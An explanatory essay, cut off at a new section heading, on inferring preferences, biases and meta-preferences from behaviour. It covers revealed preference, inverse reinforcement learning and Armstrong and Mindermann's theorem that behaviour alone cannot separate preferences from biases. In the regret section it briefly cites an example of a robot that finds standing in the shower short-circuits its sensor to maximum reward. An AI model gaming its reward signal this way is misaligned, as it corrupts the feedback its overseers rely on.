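# Inferring meta-preferences, biases and true preferences from human behaviour

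## What the learner sees and what it is asked to find

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what people want from what they do. Economists use it to predict how people will respond to a new tax or price. Computer scientists use it to build machines that act on people's behalf, because nobody knows how to write down everything those people value. Behaviour is an imperfect guide to what people want, because they make choices that they later call mistakes. People also have preferences about their own preferences, as when a smoker wishes that cigarettes had no appeal. So a learner, meaning a program or a researcher with only behaviour to go on, has to separate a person's preferences from the errors that distort their choices. It may also have to find out which of those preferences the person would rather not have.

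### Ana and the gym

Ana pays $80 a month for a gym and says she wants to exercise more. She trains about four times a month and stays on the sofa most evenings.

Ana is fictional, but her pattern is common. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who paid a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Over the life of a membership, they gave up about $600 each in savings.

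At least three accounts fit what Ana does:

- She prefers the sofa. An evening of rest is worth more to her than a workout, and the fee buys her something else: she hates paying at the door, or she likes the perks of being a member.
- She is weak-willed. Training is worth more to her than the evening off, but the effort falls tonight and the benefit comes months later, and when the moment arrives she gives the later benefit too little weight. She may have chosen the flat fee for this very reason, since it makes each extra visit free.
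- She misjudges how she will feel. Every evening she expects the workout to be far more unpleasant than it would be.

A friend who wanted to help would do something different in each case. If Ana prefers the sofa, the friend should talk her into cancelling the membership. If she is weak-willed, she might welcome a training partner who gets cross when she doesn't turn up. If she misjudges her feelings, she mostly needs reminding how last Tuesday's session went.

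DellaVigna and Malmendier compared a similar list of explanations with eight findings from their data. The high price per visit did little to distinguish between them, because it could be explained by dislike of paying per visit, the perks of membership, a wish to commit oneself, overconfidence or pressure from a salesman. Members' own forecasts were more useful, since people expected 9.50 visits a month and made 4.17. Only two explanations on the list account for that gap. Members may overestimate their future self-control, or how efficiently they will get through activities that take effort. Each of these explains all eight findings, so even this unusually rich data can't determine which is correct.

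It also leaves open where the mistake lies. A member who expects nine visits and makes four has got something wrong, but the mistake may be the forecast she made on the day she signed, and staying home may still be exactly what she prefers.

### Policy, reward function and planner

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, two AI safety researchers, supplied a notation that keeps these accounts apart. In the terms of Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a *policy*, written π, is the complete rule that gives what Ana would do in each situation. A *reward function*, R, is a numerical score of states and actions that stands for what she wants. Between them sits a *planner*, p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy:

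p(R) = π

The planner p represents all of Ana's rationality and irrationality. Any pair (p, R) that yields her policy π is a *decomposition* of π. The learner sees π, or more realistically a sample of it, and has to find R without seeing p or R directly.

In an invented example of this difficulty, the sofa has a value of 0, and a workout's value is split into its discomfort tonight and its benefit later.

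| Account of Ana | What training is worth to her | What her planner does | Value she acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers the sofa | −5 tonight, +3 later: −2 in all | adds the two correctly | −2 |
| She is weak-willed | −5 tonight, +6 later: +1 in all | halves whatever comes later | −5 + 3 = −2 |
| She misjudges how she will feel | −5 tonight, +6 later: +1 in all | takes tonight's discomfort to be 8 | −8 + 6 = −2 |

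The three rows differ in the planner, the reward function or both, but the value that drives Ana's behaviour is −2 in each, so she always stays on the sofa. In two of the rows, training would be better for her by her own preferences.

### Revealed preference

Any method for inferring what people want from their behaviour has to assume something about the planner, stated or not. The best-known such assumption in economics comes from Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice and drop all reference to mental states. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), Samuelson recalled being bothered that economists said people act to maximise their utility but, when asked what utility was, answered that people would presumably not have acted as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction. He said that without utility, this argument reduces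 to "people do what they do".

Samuelson wanted a claim that data on prices and purchases could refute, and he found it in a consistency requirement, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. The historian of economics Hands summarises the axiom in *The Road to Rationalization* as the rule that someone who chooses A when B is available will choose B only when A is unavailable. The choice of A *reveals* a preference for A over B, and a shopper who also chooses B when A is available violates the axiom.

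Economists have largely not followed Samuelson in eliminating the mind altogether, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, but the habit of inferring preferences from choices survived. This habit causes trouble when behaviour varies, as Ana's does. In the simplest version of the doctrine, also given in the encyclopedia, X is at least as good as Y for a person if the person ever chooses X from a set that also contains Y. In a month of thirty evenings, Ana chose the sofa over the gym 26 times and the gym over the sofa four times. Each is therefore at least as good as the other, and the rule makes her indifferent, which is hard to believe of someone who chooses the sofa more than six times as often as the gym. An economist can avoid this result by treating every evening as a different situation, with its own weather and its own bad day at work. But then almost no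 pattern of choices would violate the axiom, and the circularity that Samuelson complained about returns.

Mistaken beliefs can also mislead the learner. Someone who pays $80 a month for a gym membership when single visits cost $10 seems to want to go at least eight times a month, but that inference holds only if she correctly forecasts her own attendance. DellaVigna and Malmendier point out that, from the choice of contract alone, they would have concluded that monthly members attend at least twice a week, about double the actual rate.

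A learner can treat Ana's remark that she wants to exercise as one more piece of behaviour, like sitting down on the sofa, or as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry allows for both. A policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's broad sense can include the answers Ana would give to any question, but a learner with access to all of those answers still has to decide how far to believe her.

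### Inverse reinforcement learning and noisy rationality

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program is given a reward function and uses trial and error to find a policy that scores well on it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead estimates a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem as extracting the reward function from "observed, optimal behavior".

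Learning a reward function is attractive because it carries over to situations that the demonstrations never covered. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published real-world application, a model of Google Maps users' route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. A program that used Ana's reward function could, in principle, do better for her than she does for herself, whereas one that only copied her behaviour would also copy her evenings on the sofa.

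Nobody behaves optimally all the time, so most IRL work assumes *noisy rationality* instead, also called Boltzmann rationality. A noisily rational person takes better actions more often, with probabilities that follow a fixed formula:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a in situation s and continuing from there, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. β measures how strongly the person favours actions with higher Q. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best action.

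Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person always picks the best option, but its value includes a passing mood or circumstance that outsiders cannot observe, so the choices look random. Ana's rarer choices, the four evenings out of thirty when she trained, can be mistakes under the IRL interpretation, whereas economists would say she felt like training on those evenings and was right to go. The formula is the same either way, so it cannot show which interpretation is correct.

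In the language of planners, noisy rationality fixes p in advance, and the learner then solves p(R) = π for R. With two options the formula reduces to

P(gym) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[Q(gym) − Q(sofa)]))

If β = 1 and the noise acts on the value in the last column of the table, which is −2 for every version of Ana, then P(gym) = 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12, or between three and four evenings in thirty. From this frequency, a learner that assumes noisy rationality calculates ln(0.12 / 0.88) ≈ −2 and infers that the sofa is worth 2 units more than the gym. This is correct for the Ana who prefers the sofa. For the weak-willed Ana and the one who misjudges her feelings, the gym is worth 1 unit more than the sofa, so the learner gets the sign wrong. A noisily rational person with the reward function of these two Anas would have trained on 73 per cent of evenings, about 22 in thirty.

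Assuming noisier choices does not correct the inference. For any positive β, the formula gives the better of two options a probability above one half, so under this assumption a person who trains on 12 per cent of evenings must value training less than the alternative. Changing β affects the size of the estimated gap but not its direction.

More data makes the problem worse, because a bias pushes the same way every time and so looks exactly like a preference, whereas random slips average out over repeated observation. One evening on the sofa is only about 3.3 times as likely if the sofa is better by 2 as it is if the gym is better by 1, but ten in a row are roughly 140,000 times as likely. Armstrong and Mindermann note this failure in the IRL literature, where repeated suboptimal actions throw off the estimate. One response is to write particular biases into the learner's model, as *Learning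 the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does.

IRL also has an older ambiguity, which arises even when the person is perfectly rational. Rawat and Rust show that choice frequencies determine only differences in Q. Since Q combines tonight's reward with the value of everything that follows, a gap of −2 could come from a mild workout with no later benefit or a gruelling one with a large later benefit. Watching the same person in a second environment, where actions have sufficiently different consequences, can resolve this ambiguity up to a constant. But Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the ambiguity between Ana's planners can remain however many environments the learner observes.

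### Two questions about Ana

Two questions about the learner are easy to confuse. The first is whether it can tell preference from bias, which for Ana means finding the right row of the table. The second is whether it can find her *meta-preferences*, which are her preferences about which preferences to have or how to decide.

Answering one question does not answer the other. Suppose the learner knows that Ana prefers the sofa and makes no error in staying there. She may be content with that preference, or she may wish that training appealed to her more. The learner might also know that Ana would like to be keener on exercise without knowing whether staying in tonight was an error.

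Armstrong raised the second question about IRL in 2016, in a post titled *Learning (meta-)preferences*. He criticised cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a version of IRL that assumes the person knows the true reward function and wants to maximise it. He listed human habits that do not fit a model of true preferences plus noise, such as procrastination, where people put off tasks they would generally prefer to get on with. He argued that when stated and revealed preferences conflict, a machine that assumes people know their true reward function could legitimately take either as the true preferences, because nothing in its design favours one over the other.

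He suggested having the machine model meta-preferences directly. It would start from revealed preferences and correct them with a bias term, and something would count as a bias only if the person regarded it as one at some level. The machine therefore could not correct the preferences revealed by Ana's evenings until it had learned what she thinks of those evenings. But Armstrong noted that people know their own meta-preferences imperfectly, and that a machine that asks about them can influence the answers through its choice of questions.

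## Why behaviour does not separate preferences from biases

A machine could try to find Ana's biases by watching her more closely before it asks what she thinks of her evenings. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no amount of watching would be enough. To show this, they make the learner's task as easy as they can. Their learner knows how the world responds to every action and knows Ana's whole policy π, so it can already predict what she would do in any situation and would learn nothing from further observation. It only has to split π into a planner and a reward function.

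In the formal setup, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a policy picks exactly one action in each situation. Real people look less consistent, but a situation can include everything that has happened so far, so a fixed rule can produce behaviour that varies. Suppose a friend offers Ana a lift to the gym one evening a week. She goes when she is offered the lift and stays on the sofa every other evening. This rule accounts for her four or so visits a month, and the learner knows it exactly.

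### Every reward function fits

A pair (p, R) that decomposes π is *compatible* with π. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that compatibility does not restrict the reward function. For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof is to take the planner that returns π for every reward function.

So the learner can choose any reward function for Ana. For example, it could make every evening at the gym worth 1 to her and every evening on the sofa worth −1. The planner from the proof turns this into her actual policy. Under this interpretation, Ana loves the gym, but her habits take no account of that. A reward function under which she wants to be at the gym only when nobody can drive her there also fits her behaviour.

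The second half of the theorem is that, for any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. This is true by definition. Behaviour therefore rules out only planners that could never produce π, such as one that sends everybody to the gym every night. The post *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* combines the two halves to conclude that a learner can't infer someone's preferences without assuming something about their rationality, or vice versa.

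A learner that reasons with probabilities meets the same obstacle. To update its beliefs about R, it needs the probability of Ana's policy given R, which is a sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

P(p) is the learner's prior, the probability it gives each planner before seeing any behaviour. The sum cannot be computed until someone supplies that prior. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

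The planner in the one-line proof is absurd as psychology, but the learner in the theorem cannot reject it for that reason. Calling it absurd requires a judgement about how people's wants relate to what they do, and the learner has no such judgement.

The result differs from two ambiguities that IRL researchers already knew about, both of which arise even when the planner is known. The first is that multiplying all of Ana's values by three, or adding ten to each, leaves their order unchanged. This is harmless because a machine would act the same way on either set of numbers. The second is the ambiguity between tonight's reward and later benefits, which shrinks as the learner watches a rational person in more environments. More environments don't help when the planner is unknown, because each one only makes the policy longer, and the one-line proof works for the longer policy too.

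### What the learner stands to lose

A machine might be able to help Ana without knowing her reward function, by choosing actions that are tolerable under every reward function she could have. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a limit on this strategy from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). The limit uses *regret*, which is the reward that the best possible policy would have earned minus the reward that the machine's policy earns.

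The proof compares a reward function R with its negative, −R. Let M be the highest total reward that any policy can earn under R, and m the lowest. The machine follows some policy σ, which earns V under R, so its regret is M − V. Under −R the same policy earns −V, while the best available total is −m, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever σ is, which means that at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Since M − m is the largest regret possible under R, choosing the R for which it is greatest gives the bound:

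max over R of Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ × max over σ′ and R of Reg(σ′, R)

Whatever the machine does, then, some reward function makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible choice. For example, the machine might decide for Ana on a single evening, when she values either the gym at 1 and the sofa at −1, or the reverse. A wrong choice leaves her 2 worse off than the right one. Tossing a coin leaves her 1 worse off on average in both cases, which is half the maximum. The machine's safest policy is therefore to toss the coin and ignore everything it knows about her.

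This is a worst-case bound. A machine may do better, but nothing guarantees that without an assumption about the planner.

Everitt and colleagues proved their version for a different problem, in which a robot receives reward readings that may be corrupt. In one of their examples, a robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives the maximum reading. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot can't tell whether the shower readings are false, or the shower is good and the readings for baking cakes are false. For rewards between 0 and 1, they replace the true reward R with 1 − R and reverse the corruption to match, so every reading stays the same.

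A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, thought this left little new in their version. In the reviews released by NeurIPS (2018), the reviewer points out that the planner plays the same part as the corruption, and that the theorem was already in the earlier paper. This seems right. The reviewer advised them to emphasise their argument about simplicity, which was new.

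### Three simple explanations of Ana

Results of this kind are called *No Free Lunch theorems* and are common in machine learning. They show that no learning method beats the others if every possibility is equally likely. The usual solution is Occam's razor, which gives simpler explanations a higher prior. A planner that ignores all preferences and reproduces Ana's behaviour line by line doesn't sound simple, so Occam's razor might seem to rule it out.

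Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an object by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A short program can describe a thousand evenings on the sofa by printing "sofa" a thousand times. The results of a thousand coin tosses usually require a program about as long as the list of results itself.

They then construct three pairs, which they call degenerate because nobody would describe a human being that way. Two of the pairs use a reward function R_π, which gives 1 to the action the policy takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. The greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the anti-greedy planner −p_g takes the one with the lowest. The indifferent planner p_π, from the proof above, returns π for every reward function. Each pair of values in the table lists the sofa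 first and the gym second.

| Pair | Evening without a lift | Evening with a lift | How the planner chooses | Ana, on this account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | follows π regardless | wants nothing |
| (p_g, R_π) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | takes the higher value | is always fully rational |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | takes the lower value | always does what she likes least |

In every row, Ana stays on the sofa when she has no lift and goes to the gym when she has one. But a machine would treat her very differently depending on which reward function it acted on. With the first, it could do anything. With R_π, it would leave her habits as they are. With −R_π, it would get her off the sofa on the evenings when she now rests and keep her at home on the one evening when she now trains.

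The degenerate pairs are simple because they contain little besides the policy π, which every compatible pair also contains. Running any compatible pair's planner on its reward function outputs π, so adding a line or two to a program for the pair gives a program for π. A few more lines give a program for any of the three degenerate pairs. The shortest program for each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any other compatible pair.

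What counts as "slightly" depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann list the operations the argument uses: running a planner on a reward function, turning a policy into an indifferent planner or into the reward function R_π, attaching a zero reward or a greedy planner, and putting a minus sign in front of both parts of a pair. They combine these into four conversions, one to each of the three degenerate pairs and one that flips the signs. A language is *c-reasonable* if none of the four conversions adds more than c to the complexity of a pair. In such a language, the complexity of each degenerate pair is provably within c of the minimum.

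Choosing a different language does not solve the problem. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible account of Ana has the one-character name "0", and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such languages exist and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. But if the language is also c-reasonable, the degenerate pairs become short too, at most c longer than that single character. If it isn't, trivial operations such as a minus sign need long descriptions while a complete theory of human psychology needs only one character, so the designer would have written the answer into the language.

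A better reason to be cautious about this result is that the theorem leaves open whether the degenerate pairs are more probable than the sensible one. A simplicity prior usually halves the probability of an explanation with each extra bit in its program. If c is 200 bits, a degenerate pair could be within c of the minimum and still be about 10^60 times less probable than the simplest pair. A NeurIPS reviewer of the submitted draft complained that the number of pairs near the minimum grows exponentially with this kind of constant, and asked for an upper limit on it. The degenerate pairs are more probable only if the sensible pair is longer, and showing that it is longer requires a separate argument.

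### The opposite reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that treats R as p would treat −R. If (p, R) is compatible with a policy, then (−p, −R) is too, because the two minus signs cancel. Flipping the signs twice returns the original pair, so in a c-reasonable language the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c. The same holds for the sensible pair, so if the right account of Ana is that she values exercise and is weak-willed, an account in which she hates exercise and is bad at avoiding it in exactly the corresponding way is about as complex.

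The post *Future directions for ambitious value learning* goes further and claims that a method without assumptions would be likely to infer the negative of the true utility function. The proof doesn't support "likely", because which of the two comes out shorter depends on details of the language, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to be the negative.

Opposite reward functions can fit the same act, even without a contrived mathematical construction. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, given the odds, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win big and believe, given his confidence, that he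 has the tens. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and in either case Alice is acting sensibly on her beliefs.

### Is the sensible account more complicated?

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument requires the reasonable pair to be more complex than the degenerate ones, but they have not proved that it is. They conjecture (Conjecture 9) that a reasonable pair compatible with a human policy won't be close to the minimum complexity. A proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and they say that anyone who had one would probably have solved the whole problem already. They use the word to mean compatible with human judgements about rationality, and offer three arguments for the conjecture.

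A sensible account of Ana needs more detail than the degenerate ones because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is in each situation. For instance, people's bids for goods can drift towards an irrelevant number they have just seen. An account of this bias would have to give its exact size for chocolate and for wine, and for Ana as opposed to her sister. Given a planner and a reward function, the learner can calculate the person's regret in every situation. For a sensible pair, the result is a long and irregular list, while for the degenerate pairs it is trivial. The Ana who wants nothing and the Ana who is fully rational have no regret anywhere, and the Ana who always does what she likes least has the same regret at every step.

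Another argument is that people judge the same behaviour differently. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky reported in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a choice problem called the Allais paradox, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. So even when the policy is fixed, a decomposition into preferences and biases has to specify whose judgement it follows. Lastly, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour, but none has been generally accepted.

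*Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues more briefly that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour, or even their full policy, so a learner has to get the extra information from somewhere else. One commenter doubted the premise, on the grounds that behaviour contains a great deal of information and that talk of beliefs and preferences simplifies it. The reply was that "humans are always fully rational" explains all of the behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases.

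In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the results about degenerate pairs but challenged this step. Suppose the shortest program for Ana's policy runs the sensible planner on the sensible reward function. Each degenerate pair contains the policy, so the shortest program for each degenerate pair would be the sensible pair plus some extra code. A learner that tried programs in order of length would therefore reach the sensible pair first. Nothing Armstrong and Mindermann prove about degenerate pairs rules this out.

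Kokotajlo argues that their three arguments don't exclude it either. The sensible pair is very complex, but that doesn't make it more complex than the policy, which must also be very complex because it comes from a messy brain in a varied world. The pair contains information missing from the policy, but that doesn't make its program longer, because any way of generating something contains information that the thing itself lacks. People have long failed to find a simple rule, but physicists haven't finished their search either, and few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

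Armstrong's answer relied on the irregular list of regrets. A program for the sensible pair can output both the policy and the list, so it must be roughly as long as the shortest program that outputs both. Unless some short calculation gets the list from the policy, the sensible pair therefore needs a substantially longer program than the policy does, and nobody has found such a calculation. Kokotajlo replied that this assumed what was in dispute, because on his hypothesis the shortest program for the policy already contains the planner and the reward function, and the list follows from those. Armstrong agreed that this was possible, but took the failure to find a short calculation as evidence against it.

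Kokotajlo's hypothesis about complexity would be plausible if people's brains stored wants separately from the mechanism for pursuing them, but another participant in the discussion said he would be astonished if they did. Kokotajlo didn't believe the hypothesis himself. He expected the simplest model of a person to have many parts, which would leave people to debate which parts a machine should serve and which it should improve on. The disagreement among judges also counts against the hypothesis. If two cultures decompose the same policy differently, their decompositions can't both be the shortest, and there is no obvious reason for the shortest to be the one Ana would accept. So Conjecture 9 is probably true, though the evidence for it is much weaker than the proofs around it.

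In the submitted draft, a theorem depended on the assumption that the sensible pair carries a lot of information beyond the policy. One reviewer called this a strong assumption without justification, but found the authors' response convincing and raised the paper's score. Another reviewer objected that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiment on people, and that existing methods perform well enough even if they don't recover the true reward. The objection about experiments applies to Conjecture 9, which is a claim about people, but not to the theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that current IRL works for many well-specified problems. They are concerned about tasks that people do badly, where a machine that performs about as well as the person it learned from has copied that person's mistakes.

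Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to solve the learner's problem. Kokotajlo suggested that a prior for finite minds should penalise slow programs as well as long ones. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent planner with zero reward takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself. The penalty would count against a greedy planner that evaluates R_π for every available action, because each evaluation runs the whole policy again. However, Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a greedy planner that reads the reward function's source code, detects that the function is just a wrapped policy and runs the policy once.

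Limiting only the complexity of the reward function still allows the zero reward, and limiting only the complexity of the planner still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex rules out all three pairs in the table, but not mixtures, such as one in which Ana wants nothing on weekdays and is perfectly rational at weekends.

### Is this just scepticism about induction?

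Kokotajlo objected more broadly that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by laws together with initial conditions, and they could construct degenerate pairs of these too. For example, the initial condition could be an empty void, and the only law could be a list of every event that will ever happen. They could also add two cancelling minus signs to any theory. If such constructions make Occam's razor fail for preferences, they should make it fail everywhere. Since it obviously works in physics, Kokotajlo concluded that something must be wrong with the argument.

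Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains even if the learner can predict everything Ana would do, including in situations that will never arise. It therefore differs from the problem of induction, where sceptics usually doubt that past observations support predictions about the future.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates the difference with a theory called Angel General Relativity, on which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation can favour Einstein's theory over this one, but that hardly matters, because an engineer who believed in the angels would build the same satellites. Observation also can't favour either of two accounts of Ana that predict the same behaviour, but here the choice matters, because a machine would drive her to the gym if it acted on one account and hide her trainers if it acted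 on the other.

A commenter on the post gave two more troubling examples. A machine might infer that a man doesn't really want coffee and drinks it because of some limitation, such as being unable to wake up without it. It might similarly infer that people really want heroin and are mistaken not to try it, since anyone who did try it would then behave as if they wanted it. Each inference fits everything people do, given a suitable model of irrationality.

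Kokotajlo replied that physicists don't only want predictions. They also ask what would have happened if things had been different, and they need the right division into laws and initial conditions to answer. This is a fair point and weakens the contrast, but these questions are still about events, and physicists can often test the answers by setting up a similar case. The learner already has correct predictions of what Ana would do in every similar case, and still can't determine from them whether she would be better off at the gym.

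### The chocolate auction

So far the rival accounts have mostly been artificial. In *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, Armstrong (2021) gets the same result from biases and tastes that people might actually have. A person bids for chocolate in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to them. The seller describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour", and mentions a random high or low number before each sale.

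To put illustrative figures on this, say that the bidder values one kind of chocolate at 8 and the other at 6. A high number raises a bid by 1 and a low number reduces it by 1. The seller observes these bids:

| | After a high number | After a low number |
|---|---|---|
| Milk chocolate ("sweet") | 9 | 7 |
| Dark chocolate ("sour") | 7 | 5 |

Two explanations fit these bids. The more obvious one is that the bidder prefers milk chocolate and has an anchoring bias, meaning that irrelevant numbers pull their bids up or down. The other is that they enjoy naming a price close to a number they have just heard, and the pleasure is worth 1 to them. In that case, the same shift in the bids reflects a preference, and they have no bias.

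Their taste in chocolate is just as uncertain. Suppose that they prefer dark chocolate, at 8 to 6, but that the pleasant associations of "sweet" add 2 to their bids and the unpleasant ones of "sour" take off 2. Armstrong calls this a connotation bias. For milk chocolate after a high number they bid 6 + 2 + 1 = 9, and for dark chocolate after a low number 8 − 2 − 1 = 5, as before. Or the words might change how much they enjoy eating the chocolate, which would again turn a bias into a preference. That makes six bidders with identical bids:

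| Value of the chocolate itself | What else the bidder enjoys | Biases |
|---|---|---|
| milk 8, dark 6 | nothing | anchoring |
| milk 8, dark 6 | naming prices near a number just heard | none |
| milk 6, dark 8 | nothing | anchoring, connotation |
| milk 6, dark 8 | naming prices near a number just heard | connotation |
| milk 6, dark 8 | chocolate with an attractive description | anchoring |
| milk 6, dark 8 | both of these | none |

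A friend buying a present should get milk chocolate for the first two bidders and dark for the next two. For the last two, milk is better if both descriptive labels stay on, and dark is better if the friend removes both.

Letting the bidder choose the number that the seller mentions would distinguish an anchoring bias from a preference for naming nearby prices. Someone who enjoys naming nearby prices will ask for a low number, so that they can do so and still bid less. Someone who knows they have an anchoring bias will ask for the number they already intended to bid, to cancel the effect. If they don't know about the bias, they will pick any number. To test for connotation, the seller could call the dark chocolate "savoury" and see whether the bids rise.

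The first experiment would eliminate three of the six bidders as described, and the second would eliminate two or four, depending on the result. But neither would eliminate the corresponding types of explanation. If the bidder asks for the number they meant to bid, a learner can still call them fully rational by assuming they also enjoy naming their real valuation when someone asks for a number. People reject this addition as contrived.

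Armstrong argues that they do so because they already assume that other people want money, find one pound as good as another, are fairly efficient at getting money, and either know about anchoring or believe the number to be irrelevant. The test with "savoury" works only for an experimenter who knows which words have pleasant associations. A learner without these assumptions has no reason to find the extra pleasure contrived. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, the learner also has the results of every such experiment before anyone runs it, since a complete policy includes what the bidder would do in each one.

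Experiments are still worth doing. They can't supply the assumptions, but researchers who share assumptions can use experiments to choose between the explanations those assumptions allow. DellaVigna and Malmendier's eight findings narrowed their list of explanations in this way.

### Counting only goals that make behaviour simpler

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test that would exclude the degenerate pairs without mentioning human psychology. Under this test, a goal is worth attributing to someone only if it is much simpler than the behaviour it explains. For example, the goal of winning at chess is much simpler to describe than a player's individual moves. R_π fails the test because its description includes the whole policy and so is no simpler than the policy.

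In her definition, a policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there are a utility function U (a score for whole histories, in place of a reward for single steps) and a set of beliefs ζ about the world such that every policy π′ that scores at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ) + C(U) + g

C measures complexity, counting computing time and memory as well as length. D(ζ) measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard prior that favours simple worlds. A larger g means that a policy has to do more work beyond stating the goal and the beliefs. With R_π as the goal, C(U) is about as large as C(π), so g is close to zero. With zero reward, every policy scores equally well, including the simplest ones, so g is no larger. The sign-flipped pair also fails, because the definition depends only on how well a policy achieves a goal, and Ana's policy is very bad at achieving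 the opposite of her goal.

This definition improves on plain simplicity, which can't do any of these things. But it excludes the sign-flipped pair by assuming that people's behaviour tends to promote their goals, which is a normative assumption about the planner. Most people would accept that assumption, but it doesn't help much with biases. If a bias is regular enough, a slightly different goal may explain the behaviour better than the true goal does, and the learner would then mistake the bias for a preference.

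Ana's evenings are also too simple for the test. A policy always scores as well as itself, so g can't be larger than C(π) minus the number of bits needed to describe the goal and the beliefs. "Go if there is a lift" takes so few bits that g stays near zero whatever she wants. The learner would need to observe much more of her life.

Kosoy hoped to show that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals under her measure. She later said that her formal statement of this conjecture was probably false, though another version might hold. She also suggested allowing for human limits by treating a person as doing the best they can with a certain amount of computation, and having the machine do better at the same goal with more computation. That would deal with mistakes that come from too little thinking, but it isn't clear that Ana would go to the gym if she could think faster.

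*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines another measure and gives algorithms for computing it. It adapts the measure from maximum causal entropy, a framework IRL researchers use to model noisily rational behaviour, so the measure also starts from an assumption about how goals lead to actions.

### Looking inside the head

The learner might do better with access to the mechanism that produces the behaviour. In the poker example, suppose Alice is a program and the learner can read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The first version is trying to win money, and the second is trying to lose because she is pursuing Bob. The learner can see this difference in the code but not in the call alone.

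This works only if the parts of the code do what their names suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" has that meaning to a programmer who reads English, but the parts of a brain have no labels. Armstrong illustrated this in a talk with a diagram of an agent. In it, observations feed into knowledge, knowledge affects preferences, and both feed into a choice of action. If someone erases the labels, the knowledge and preferences boxes can swap places and the diagram still fits. He added that even the border between the agent and the world is uncertain, since drivers often say they can feel the wheels of their car.

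Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, objected that people have a richer notion of preference than "anything inside your head that affects your decisions". For example, someone who prefers a thing is more inclined to choose it. Armstrong agreed that the learner needs a richer notion, but said that adding structure to the model rules out a huge number of possible accounts and still leaves far too many. He hoped that once a machine had enough of a start to use psychology research, it could get most of the remaining assumptions there, because that research already contains many judgements about what is and isn't a bias.

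People routinely judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and they often agree. The No Free Lunch theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. For example, a friend who hears about Ana's gym membership doesn't consider whether she secretly hates exercise and is bad at avoiding it. A machine would need some of the same assumptions, which its designers could write in or it could learn from examples that people have labelled. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple assumptions would be enough for the machine to infer the rest from data.

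## What a meta-preference is

Ana could supply some of those labels herself. When she says she wishes she were keener on exercise, she is judging one of her own preferences. Armstrong's *Learning (meta-)preferences* proposed using such judgements to identify a person's biases. A machine that did this for Ana would have to tell those judgements apart from everything else she wants. Philosophers and economists worked out the idea of a preference about preferences in the 1970s, first for desires and then for whole rankings.

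### Desires about desires

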